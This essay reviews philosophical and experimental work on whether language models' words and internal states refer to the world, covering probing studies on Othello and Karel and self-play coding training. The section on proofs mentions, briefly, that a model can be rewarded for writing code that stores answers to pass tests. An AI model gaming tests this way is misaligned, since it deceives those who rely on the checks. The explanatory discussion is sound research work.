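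The Peano case shows that people can refer to someone by a name they picked up from others, but not that everything with the right history refers. When a photocopier prints "Peano", the word has the same history as the original, but the photocopier isn't referring to anyone. Kripke also required new speakers to intend to use the name for the same person as those they got it from. Someone who names a dog Napoleon doesn't intend this, so their use of the name for the dog doesn't refer to the emperor. Whether a language model can meet this condition depends on what counts as an intention. Consistently using "Peano" for the mathematician and distinguishing him from other people with the same name might count, but a critic can insist that an intention requires a mind.

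Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out that while a photocopied sentence gets its meaning from its author, a language model mostly produces new sentences that no particular person ever thought or said. Those sentences have no author whose meaning they could carry.

### Two conditions for reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what would make a model's internal states refer to something even if nobody interpreted them. A language model calculates with vectors, which are lists of numbers, so they call this the vector grounding problem. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding and argue that only one matters here, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. The others connect words to sensory images, to other words, to a shared understanding between speakers or to a store of facts. All of these are representations that need their own connection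 to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same objection to Harnad's proposal that words get their meaning from the senses.

From philosophical theories of how brain states represent things, they take two conditions.

- **Causal information.** The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must use that information.
- **A history of selection.** The state must exist because carrying the information was useful, in the way that hearts exist because pumping blood kept animals alive.

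Carrying information about something isn't enough to represent it, since every effect carries information about its cause and most effects don't represent anything. Selection adds the possibility of error. For example, some neurons in the visual system evolved to detect edges, so when an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge, that counts as a mistake.

Text can satisfy the condition about information, because people write about a world they perceive and act in. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare a model to someone who has never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it. In a later blog post with the same title as their paper, they make the same point about quarks and ancient cities, which people learn about from books, diagrams and instruments. They add that models depend on such sources for everything, which makes them substantially different from animals and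 people.

The condition about selection is harder to meet. Predicting the next token is a task within language, since success depends only on which token comes next in the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the training that follows this stage. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the more accurate one. Training then makes the preferred answers more likely. Internal states that track the facts help to produce such answers, so the training strengthens them. These states then have the function of carrying information about the world, and they fail at it when the model gives a false answer.

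They argue more tentatively that prediction alone can sometimes do this. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so tracking the situation can be more efficient for a model than memorising the descriptions. They think this is most likely in domains with strict rules, such as board games, where they rely on experiments that look inside trained models.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about accuracy has a weak point, because the judges reward what they believe to be true. If the judges all share a mistake, training will strengthen states that reproduce it, and one could then say that the states' function is to track the judges' opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that schoolchildren are in the same position. A pupil whose teacher marks a correct answer wrong is still learning about chemistry, and most of the marks depend on chemistry.

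Another philosopher, Grindrod, finds it odd that such a small part of training should decide whether a model's words mean anything, when that part isn't what makes models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that reference and impressive performance are separate matters. An untrained model's random starting numbers could, by chance, match those of a fully trained model. The two would then give the same answers to every question, but Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that only the trained model's states would refer to anything, because the other has no history. If they are right, reference makes no difference to what a system can do at that moment, and a critic can't infer from a lack of reference that a model will fail at anything.

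On this account, borrowed reference still counts as reference, as it does when people talk about quarks. But Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states can be about things, not that the model understands them or has a mind. One reader of the blog post objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, but this doesn't count against their claim.

### Does the problem arise at all?

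Gubelmann thinks there is no symbol grounding problem to solve. On this view, the problem comes from the theory that people think by manipulating symbols in an inner language. Nobody speaks this language or corrects anyone else's use of it, so it is mysterious how its symbols could mean anything. English isn't mysterious in this way, because its speakers follow rules for using it. "This is a dog" has a meaning and "tkr br drkg" doesn't, because speakers have rules for using the first but not the second. Gubelmann thinks Bender and Koller see a problem for language models only because they assume words get their meaning by corresponding to things.

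If meaning lies in rules of use, a model could infer those rules from text, because people who follow rules leave patterns in what they write. Bender and Koller predicted that such a model would eventually reveal that it did not understand language, but results so far fit better with Gubelmann's prediction that there is no limit in principle to how well language models can use language.

Gubelmann argues that the grounding problem doesn't arise inside the model either, because language models have no inner language whose symbols would need grounding. The usual reason for thinking that people have one is that they reason systematically, and in 2024 Gubelmann saw no solid evidence that models do. Gubelmann accepts that the argument would need another look if researchers found good reasons to suppose that models have inner symbols. This part of the argument therefore gets weaker as models get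 better at systematic reasoning, which makes it an awkward defence of machine intelligence.

Gubelmann sees hardly any difference between borrowed reference and the ordinary kind. "Peano" refers to Peano because of how a community uses the name, and every member relies on that use. It is harder to establish whether a model is a member. Gubelmann draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that using language involves making commitments and being answerable for them. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé argue that a model which adjusts its parameters after negative feedback hasn't accepted a reason or taken responsibility for anything. In their view, people use models within the practice of language without the models taking part in it.

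### Circumventing the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé set out their own position with a diagram of two routes from a question to a claim about the world. A person can consult texts and interpret them, or write a prompt and interpret the model's output. The diagram also has an arrow for experience that runs directly from people to the world, but no such arrow for the model. They count an answer as sound if an ideal reader could draw every claim in it from reliable texts. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers, it made a claim that the airline's own documents didn't support.

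The diagram makes the position clear, but it can't show that models never interpret anything, because Floridi, Jia and Tohmé made interpretation a human step when they drew it. They say a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", rather than the fact itself. Yet they allow that a person can gain a connection to Paris by reading reliable documents written by others. If reading is enough for a person who has never been to France, they need to explain why it isn't enough for a model.

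Their explanation is that the person also has experience of other things and belongs to a community whose members hold each other responsible. They apply the same standard to robots, whose sensors they say only produce more representations. This makes experience the deciding factor, much as Harnad makes feeling part of understanding. They acknowledge that models can be effective sources of information without any understanding.

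Most people can refer to Peano only because other speakers passed his name on to them. This counts against the claim that a language model inherits reference without possessing it. The comparison is imperfect, because those people have met other human beings and know what kind of thing Peano was, while a model trained only on text has had no direct contact with the world. Kripke's account of how names pass from speaker to speaker leaves open whether a speaker needs some such contact before borrowing other references from other people.

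In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, published in June 2026, the physicist Joo Yull Rhee suggests that both sides oversimplify reference by picturing a single word hooking onto a single thing. Nobody can check another person's mind for such a hook. People judge that someone is talking about Paris from how the person uses the word, answers questions, accepts corrections and tells Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee calls this whole pattern a referential profile. People's profiles also include memories and feelings, and two people can talk about Paris successfully even if their profiles differ greatly.

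Text contains traces of these profiles, and training can turn them into patterns of numbers that a model uses in the right contexts. The word "Paris" should activate different associations in a question about the Louvre than in one about Texas. Rhee concludes that models may have derivative reference, which comes from human practice and isn't the same as human reference. This seems to make derivative reference a lesser kind. But Rhee judges whether other people refer to things by how they perform in public, and by that test a model that used "Paris" as well as a person did would be referring just as much. A model with no camera would still fail some tests that people can pass, such as pointing to the Eiffel Tower.

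Rhee's account and that of Coelho Mollo and Millière both depend on what happens inside a model. A model could give the right answers about Paris without any internal state that keeps track of the city. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues treat the question of whether language models understand language as open. They describe growing evidence about what the models' internal states encode, but sparse evidence about how the models use those states to process language.

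## What have experiments found inside models trained on text?

When a language model processes the word "Paris", it turns the word into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer changes that vector before the model predicts the next token. Nobody can tell what the vector represents just by looking at the numbers, but researchers can test whether it contains a particular fact, such as which continent Paris is on, and whether the model uses that fact.

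### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from a model's internal states. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's states distinguish European cities from Asian ones. She runs the model on the names of 1,000 cities and saves its internal state for each as a vector. She trains the probe on 800 of the vectors, labeled with the right continent, and tests it on the other 200. If it gets nearly all of them right, the vectors contain enough information to tell the continents apart.

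The main weakness of this method is that the probe may learn the fact on its own. If the vectors only recorded how each name is spelled, a powerful probe could learn that names ending in "-burg" are usually European, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had learned some geography. One precaution is to use a linear probe, which only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so it can't compute much. Another is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. Any accuracy it achieves there comes from the input and the probe.

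Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring every probe against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that simple features of the input would give, and the ceiling is the best score anyone could get from the whole input. What matters is how much of the gap the probe covers:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one test, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the model received a different kind of data. The score fell because the new data was less informative, and the model's internal states were as good as before. The ceiling for the score had dropped from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered 78 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82 per cent after it.

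Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a model's internal state contains some information, not that the model uses it. Researchers get stronger evidence by testing cause and effect. They change the internal state so that it carries a different fact, let the model continue, and check whether its output changes to match.

### From colour words to a game board

In an early study, Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared the internal states of the language model BERT with a standard colour space, a three-dimensional map on which similar-looking colours lie close together. Orange, for example, falls between red and yellow. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports that the comparison found a geometric connection between the two. The model had learned from text part of the arrangement of colours that people see, though a match of this kind doesn't show whether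 the model uses it.

Li and colleagues chose the board game Othello because its world is simple enough to check completely. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The record of each game listed only the squares played, such as F4. They gave the network no rules and no picture of a board.

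After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a network newly trained without any of the games that began with one particular opening move of the four possible, about a quarter of all possible games, still made errors only 0.02 per cent of the time.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. A nonlinear probe, which can do some computing of its own, was wrong about only 1.7 per cent of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network. Linear probes were always wrong about at least 20 per cent. The nonlinear probe may therefore have been working out the board itself instead of reading it from the network, a doubt that van Duijn and colleagues also raise.

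The intervention made this less likely. The researchers adjusted the network's states until the probe's reading of one square changed, for example from white to black. They then compared the network's next predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made 0.12 errors per case on average, compared with 2.68 when they left its states unchanged. On boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The network can't have memorised the right answers for those boards, because no game in its training could have reached them.

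A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong labels. Othello-GPT records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the code for a black disc switches with every move. When they relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe's accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent. They could also change the network's predictions by adding a single vector for "mine" or "yours", which left an average of 0.10 errors per case. Because the probe could now recover the board with a simple sum, it was no longer plausible that the probe had computed the board itself. The earlier failure also shows that a poor probe score can mean researchers have guessed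 the wrong code.

The board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, and more often towards the end, the network sometimes found the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has shortcuts for late positions, when most of the remaining empty squares may be legal moves. But changing the board in late positions still changed the predictions, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

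Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven kinds of language model. Instead of using probes, they looked for a way to map one model's internal states onto another's, and found that different models had learned very similar features. With the most training data, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the models' single moves were illegal, but the error rate rose to between 3 and 6 per cent when they were asked for two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard present their results as a counterexample to Bender and Koller and to Harnad. The results show that a spatial layout can emerge from sequences of symbols, but models can agree with each other without being connected to anything outside them.

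Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024) moved from games to ordinary language models, using linear probes to read off the coordinates of places and the dates of events. Judging how much the models contribute is harder here, because names contain so much information. Someone who has never heard of a town called San Lorenzo can still guess that it isn't in Norway. Garg re-examined four well-known claims, that language models represent geography, the Othello board, truth and the demographics of their users, and calculated a baseline for each from the text alone. Some of the claims held, but the text largely explained others.

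### How far models rely on these maps

If a model has learned how a domain works, that knowledge should help it with new tasks in the same domain. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a network trained on simulated planetary orbits. The network accurately predicted the paths of planets, even in solar systems it hadn't encountered. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on each planet. A system that had learned Newton's mechanics should find this easy, because force is central to the theory. But the network's force predictions were poor, and the law of gravity they implied made no physical sense and changed depending on which part of the data the researchers tested.

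The result counts against the idea that good prediction automatically produces a deep theory. But Kepler also predicted orbits very well without Newton's law, and the network's original training didn't require it to work out forces. An agent that predicts well without knowing the underlying law has still learned something about planets, though less than a physicist knows.

Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello models. They assigned each board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, taught a model a few of the labels, and tested its guesses for the rest. A model that organises its knowledge by position should treat two games alike if, and only if, they lead to the same board. The models did this only weakly, and tended to group positions by their legal moves even when the boards were different. This makes sense because they were trained only to predict legal moves, and two boards with the same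 legal moves call for the same answer. It also fits the interventions, because a model can use a representation of the board to predict moves without relying on it most when learning something new.

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), researchers tried to trick move-predicting models into making illegal moves. They found only a weak causal link between the board a probe could read inside a model and the move the model predicted. The probe was often right about the board when the model's move was wrong. Training the model and the probe together, in the hope that a better board would improve the moves, made almost no difference. So even though one small network uses its board, another model may not use what a probe can find in it.

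### Thousands of words, rated by people and models

Words such as "flower" involve smells, colours, textures and memories of walking through gardens. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked how much of this a model can learn from language. They compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings that psychologists had already collected from 829 people in one survey and 3,500 in another. They didn't look inside the models.

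The ratings covered 18 features. Seven are what the researchers call non-sensorimotor, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is. Six concern the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Five concern movement, such as how much they experience it through actions of the hand or torso. Xu and colleagues tested two models trained only on text, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, and two trained on text and images, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The researchers gave the models almost the same instructions they gave people, but had to ask what "human beings" experience because the models kept answering that they had no body.

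GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with people's average ratings for pleasantness and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Because people also disagree with each other, the researchers compared each model with individual people too. They counted how often a model's agreement with a person was not clearly lower than another person's.

| Kind of feature | Number of features | Comparisons where a model did as well as a person |
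|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 5 | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 had all six successes on sensory and motor features. The two text-only models had none, though they matched people on some other features. Xu and colleagues suggest that movement may be so difficult because people rarely describe it in words, or because knowledge of it depends more on having a body.

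To find out what visual training added, the researchers used the human ratings to measure how closely each feature is related to vision. Imageability, which is how easily a word brings a picture to mind, is closely related to vision, while taste is hardly related at all. They then compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and Gemini with PaLM. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had visual training, showed the most improvement on the features closest to vision, including some that aren't strictly visual, such as touch. How closely a feature is related to vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across features, but only 26 per cent in Gemini's.

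This is suggestive, but the models in each pair also differ in many other ways, and their makers haven't published the details. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, did about as well as GPT-4. They treat this as support for their conclusion because DeepSeek-V3 also struggled with sensation and movement. But DeepSeek-V3 is text-only, so better training on text might explain some of the improvement that they link to images. In their commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how far sensory experience is already embedded in language. If much of it is, the effects of language and sensory experience would be hard to separate.

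Newer models do better at rating words. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 751 nouns and 14 features. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, where the estimated maximum was 0.87, and larger models did better. But the gap was much wider when the models had to list whatever came to mind for an abstract word such as "justice". People often mention feelings, while the models gave more word associations. No model's correlation with people was above 0.38, compared with about 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models were no better.

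Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside two small models from Google's Gemma 3 family, whose ratings matched human ratings least well on the sensory dimensions. They found internal features that tracked human ratings on every dimension they tested, including the sensory ones, and in some cases more closely than the model's own answers did. Picking the best match from many candidate features can make the match look closer than it is, and the researchers call this part of their work exploratory. Still, the result suggests that a model's internal states can contain more information than its answers show.

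In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's sensory and motor ratings of about 2,400 English words, then tested it on about 1,600 others. The similarity between the overall pattern of its ratings and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English figure to 0.58, even though the Dutch ratings didn't cover movement. Teaching the same material as questions and answers helped far less.

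The extra training involved no camera or body, and it couldn't have directly taught the model about words it didn't include. The model must already have had information about those words that it wasn't using to rate them. Wu and colleagues' result therefore makes poor ratings weaker evidence that a model lacks knowledge. That knowledge may not have come from text alone, because GPT-4o-mini also accepts images. Taste improved least of the 11 features, from 0.36 to 0.56, possibly because most words have very low taste ratings, which give the model little to learn from.

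These studies measure how closely a model's ratings match people's, not how much the model knows. A model could misjudge how strongly people associate "hammer" with the hand and still correctly explain how to use a hammer. Studies of blind people also show that someone can give a rating without having experienced what it describes.

### What people born blind know about colour

Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no vision represented colour concepts much as sighted people do. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews research which found that people born blind agree with sighted people on most aspects of how animals look, but learn colour least well.

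One plausible reason is that people can work out many features from others. Someone who learns that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers, wings and a beak, but not that it has a red breast. Touch also reveals shape and texture but not colour. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* attributes what people with little or no sight know about colour largely to language, bodily experience and the other senses. They can link red with heat, for instance, because they have felt heat and heard hot things called red.

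It is hard to tell how much of this comes from reasoning and how much from patterns in language. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* points out that even simple models built from which words appear together, with no mechanism for inference, can contain knowledge that looks inferred. If texts about birds often mention feathers, the model will also place a new word that appears in similar sentences close to "feathers".

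Blind people's knowledge of colour is the closest human parallel to a text-only model's knowledge of the world. Blind people can know how colours relate to one another, what they are used for and which objects have them, without seeing any. This counts against the idea that a concept is empty without the matching sensation. The parallel is limited, though, because a blind person has a body and other senses, and talks with people about things they are both dealing with, while a text-only model has only text to learn from. The research on blind people therefore shows that language can fill in for one missing sense, but it does not show that language can replace all of them.

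Results for current models are also hard to attribute to language alone. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4's ratings of the associations between various concepts and 71 colours correlated strongly with people's ratings. But GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text. BERT's map of colours is clearer evidence about language, though it is less impressive.

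### Do text and image models converge?

If text and images both carry information about the same world, models trained separately on each might organise that information in similar ways. Researchers can test this by comparing which things each model treats as similar. They can't compare the models' vectors number by number, because each model has its own coordinates and its vectors may have a different number of entries.

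One way to compare two models is to take 1,000 photographs with captions, give the photographs to an image model and the captions to a language model, and find each item's ten nearest neighbours in both. If a photograph of a dog and its caption have four neighbours in common, the overlap for that item is 40 per cent. The score is the average overlap across all the items. Two unrelated models would score about 1 per cent by chance, so a score of 20 per cent would be strong evidence of shared structure, even though most of the neighbours would be different. Another way is to list the distances between all pairs of items in each model and calculate the correlation between the two lists. Xu and colleagues used a version of this to compare models with people.

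Xie and Alanwar report research showing that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways. They also cite evidence that the middle layers of language models place inputs with the same meaning close together, whatever the language or medium. But they report that language models reproduce the boundaries of human categories while losing fine distinctions within them. Text also matches human experience least well in ratings of sensory and motor features.

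Models can also develop similar structure for reasons other than the structure of the world. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, and they write captions to match pictures, so both kinds of data reflect human interests. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models from different companies agreed with one another about abstract words much more than they agreed with people, and suggest that overlapping training data may be part of the reason. Language can also affect how a model groups things. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* reports that GPT-4 sorted the same colour codes into different categories when prompted in English and in Russian, which has two basic words for blue.

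Convergence is therefore good evidence that text carries much of the structure found in images. It is weaker evidence that every model will end up with the same complete representation of reality, and it gives little evidence about taste or movement, which photographs barely record.

### Why a map isn't yet a reference

If a model's internal states match the structure of something in the world, that narrows down what the states could be about, but something else has to determine which thing they are about. In Othello, for example, rotating the board by 180 degrees, so that A1 becomes H8 and F4 becomes C5, turns every legal game into another legal game. A model trained on a list of random legal games could therefore learn the layout perfectly and use it to choose moves, but nothing in the list would show which corner of a real board is A1. People settle that by convention when they label the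 board.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that what a state refers to depends on its causal links to the thing and its history of being useful. Interventions can show that a state helps the model to predict correctly, which bears on its usefulness, but they don't establish the causal links. A program generated the 20 million random games, so there were no real discs for the network's states to refer to. At most, the states are about positions in an abstract game. Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 140,000 championship games played by people. That version has a causal link to real matches, but its internal board was less accurate than that of the version trained on random games, with at least 9.4 per cent of squares wrong.

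Gilestro argues in *The Mimicry Trap* that findings such as recoverable world models rule out crude accounts of language models as mere mimics. Gilestro also accepts that someone could agree that these internal representations exist and still deny that they have grounded meaning.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello work as support for the view that language models build world models, and linked this to a qualified claim that they understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) replies that the interventions show that the network uses a representation of the board to make predictions, but that calling this representation a world model doesn't establish understanding. A good Othello player knows, for example, that corners are valuable because a disc in a corner can never be trapped. A network trained to continue random games doesn't need to learn that, even if it tracks the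 corners accurately.

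## Does writing and running code teach a model what programs do?

In the programming language Python, 7 // 2 gives 3. A beginner might mistake the two slashes for ordinary division and expect 3.5, but the computer still gives 3. People chose Python's rules, just as they settled the meanings of English words, but a computer can apply Python's rules on its own. It can therefore usually check a claim about what a program does with a given input by running the program, whereas checking a sentence about horses requires somebody who knows something about horses.

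Computer scientists often describe what a program does by its trace, the series of states it goes through as it runs. If a program sets x to 2, adds 3 and doubles the result, its trace is 2, 5, 10. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) treats a program's meaning as the set of all its traces, one for each possible input. The steps that lead to the 10 don't depend on a reader, so researchers can test whether a model has learned them, even if, as Searle could object, the 10 stands for a number only because people read it that way.

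### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard used Karel, a teaching language from the 1970s for steering a robot around a grid. Their version had five commands: move forward one square, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker. The robot stayed where it was if an obstacle blocked its way.

Jin and Rinard had a computer generate 500,000 random programs, each six to ten commands long, in a language designed by people. The computer ran each program on five random grids, each eight squares by eight. The training text listed the five grids before and after, one square at a time, and then the program. It never showed a grid partway through a run. Jin and Rinard trained a language model with 350 million parameters to predict the next token of this text. The model's parameters started as random numbers, so it had not already learned from human writing.

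For the test, the model received 10,000 new sets of grids and had to write a program for each. A program counted as correct if it turned all five starting grids into the right final grids. By the end of training, 92.4 per cent of the programs were correct.

The model learned to write varied programs before it learned to write correct ones. For the first half of training, only about 10 per cent of its programs worked, and at one point it answered every question with the same nine commands to pick up a marker. Over the next quarter its programs became much more varied, but only 25 per cent were correct. Nearly all the remaining improvement came in the last quarter.

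Jin and Rinard then used probes to test whether the model tracked the robot. They saved the model's internal state as it wrote each command and trained probes to predict three things about the robot at that moment: which way it was facing, how far it was from its starting square, and whether there was an obstacle in front of it. A probe with one hidden layer, slightly more powerful than a linear probe, scored 79.1 out of 100 on the three combined. In the second half of training, the scores and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

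These scores alone don't show that the model tracked the robot. Its internal state might have held only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far, and the probe might have learned to work out the robot's position from them. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and the internal states but changed what the commands meant. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In another, all five commands changed. For example, "turn right" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left. They ran the programs again under the new meanings and trained new probes to find the new positions in the old internal states. If those states held only the starting grids and the commands, the new probes should have done about as well as the original ones.

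| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The new probes did worse in every case, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the model had learned something about what the commands really do. They expected only a small drop from swapping left and right, because the robot's new path mirrors the old one unless an obstacle gets in the way, so a probe can easily convert one into the other.

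The drop for the fully changed commands is harder to interpret. Four of the five commands now turn the robot, compared with two originally, and the extra turns might lower any probe's accuracy. The training text also shows where the robot ends up under the original meanings, which could help the original probes more than the new ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model tracked the robot to some extent than of how well it did so. Li and colleagues altered their Othello model's internal states to see whether its moves changed, but Jin and Rinard didn't run a similar test to see whether their model's programs changed.

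There was weaker evidence that the model's states contained information about commands it had not yet written. The most powerful probe scored 77.3 when predicting the robot's state two commands ahead, compared with 75.6 for assuming that nothing would change. But for one command ahead, the probe scored 79.2, lower than the 83.9 for the same assumption.

The version of Karel used here is a toy language. It has no loops, which repeat commands, and no branches, which choose between commands depending on the situation. Each command produces one new state, so a ten-command program always takes ten steps. In ordinary programs, the number of steps often depends on the input, which is much of why it is hard to predict what they do.

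The training text also contained the results of running every program, so the model didn't learn meaning from code alone. The grids work like unit tests, which Bender and Koller thought a learner could use only if its developer had equipped it to do so. Jin and Rinard's model wasn't specially equipped to use the grids, and learned to use them only because they helped it predict the program. Still, Jin and Rinard made this easy by giving every program five correct examples in the same format, which code on the internet rarely has.

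### Setting and solving its own problems

Jin and Rinard's model learned from records of programs it had not run itself, but a model can also learn from the results of running its own code. In the usual method, people supply many problems with tests, the model writes code for each problem, and a verifier runs the tests on that code. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the attempts that passed.

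Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the human problem-setters from this stage. In their system, one language model both invents and solves problems, and Python checks its work. Each problem starts from a program, an input and the program's output for that input. For example, a program that adds up the squares of a list of numbers gives 14 for the input [1, 2, 3]. The system can turn this program, input and output into three kinds of problem.

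- **Deduction.** The model sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction.** The model sees the program and the output, and finds an input that would produce it. [3, 2, 1] is as good an answer as [1, 2, 3], so Python runs the program on the model's answer and compares the outputs.
- **Induction.** The model sees some inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program. Python then tests it on other inputs that the model hasn't seen.

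For deduction and abduction problems, training repeats the following steps.

1. The model reads a few earlier problems and writes a new program with an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. It rejects the problem if the program crashes, uses software packages that could do damage, or gives different outputs on the two runs. Otherwise it stores the output.
3. The model tries to solve the problem several times, and Python checks each answer.
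4. Training adjusts the model according to how well it set the problem and how well it solved it.

The system began with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say it could have started without any.

The reward for setting a problem depends on s, the share of attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

If the model solves its problem twice in eight tries, s is 0.25 and the reward is 0.75. The reward is zero if it succeeds all eight times, because the problem is too easy, and also if it never succeeds, which stops the model from collecting rewards for impossible puzzles. Otherwise, the reward is highest for problems the model can only just solve (0.875 for one success in eight, compared with 0.5 for four), although Zhao and colleagues describe the formula as favouring moderate difficulty.

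Zhao and colleagues tested the system on problems written by people. Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model that specialises in code, from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics. Its overall average rose to 50.4. The best rival model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 problems chosen by people, scored 48.6. The gain in mathematics is more surprising than the gain in coding, because the system had practised only on code. Models trained on human coding problems improved by an average of just 0.65 points in mathematics.

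The "zero" in the name refers only to this last stage of training. Qwen's developers had already trained the starting model on an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people, and the results depended heavily on what it had learned from that text. The code-specialised version began 3.6 points behind the general version in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. With a different starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, the overall gain was 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 points from training on human mathematics problems.

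Some of the improvement may also have come from further training of any kind. The general version of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 39.8 to about 47 after training with Absolute Zero, but the company's own version, trained to follow instructions, also scored about 47. Zhao and colleagues' result therefore shows that a model that has already learned from people can improve without new problems from them, but not that a model can learn to program without people.

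### Proofs instead of tests

A program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Suppose the tests for a sorting program check only three lists. A program that only stored the right answers for those three lists would pass, and training would reward the model for writing it.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by replacing tests with proofs. Its model writes specifications, which state mathematically what a program must do for every permitted input. The model then tries to write a program that meets each specification, along with the extra statements a proof needs. A verifier called Verus accepts the program only if it can prove the program meets the specification. Verus sometimes rejects a correct program because it can't complete the proof, so Wilf and colleagues trained the model only on accepted programs and didn't penalise it for rejected ones.

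The process began with 274 specifications derived from problems people had written, but the model never trained on human solutions. It attempted each problem ten times, and its success rate determined whether the problem was labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible. Wilf and colleagues then showed it labelled examples and asked for new problems of each difficulty. This controlled difficulty only roughly, since the model solved the problems meant to be easy 55 per cent of the time and those meant to be hard 36 per cent of the time.

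Even so, the method worked well for a small model with 3 billion parameters. On MBPP, a separate set of problems, the model's first attempt was correct 25 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent after training on the original specifications alone. When Wilf and colleagues skipped verification and trained on all the model's solutions, right or wrong, the figure was again 11 per cent, and results on two other sets of problems also fell by about half. The improvement therefore came largely from the verifier, not just from practice on more problems.

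A verifier can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what anyone wanted. For example, if a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

### From puzzles to simulated worlds

More recent systems set themselves longer tasks. *SPADE* (2026) extends self-play to executable environments that it generates itself. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) uses existing environments, including a household described in text and AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and computer apps. One model explores the environment, carries out a task of its own choosing, and writes a description of it. The system saves the state of the environment at the end and at useful points along the way. A second model then tries to do the task from the description, and the system compares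 the states this model reaches with the saved ones.

The saved states make partial credit possible. If a task has three recorded steps, such as finding an apple, picking it up and putting it in the fridge, an attempt that completes two of them earns two-thirds of the reward. Without partial credit, a model that always fails would get the same reward for its better attempts as for its worse ones.

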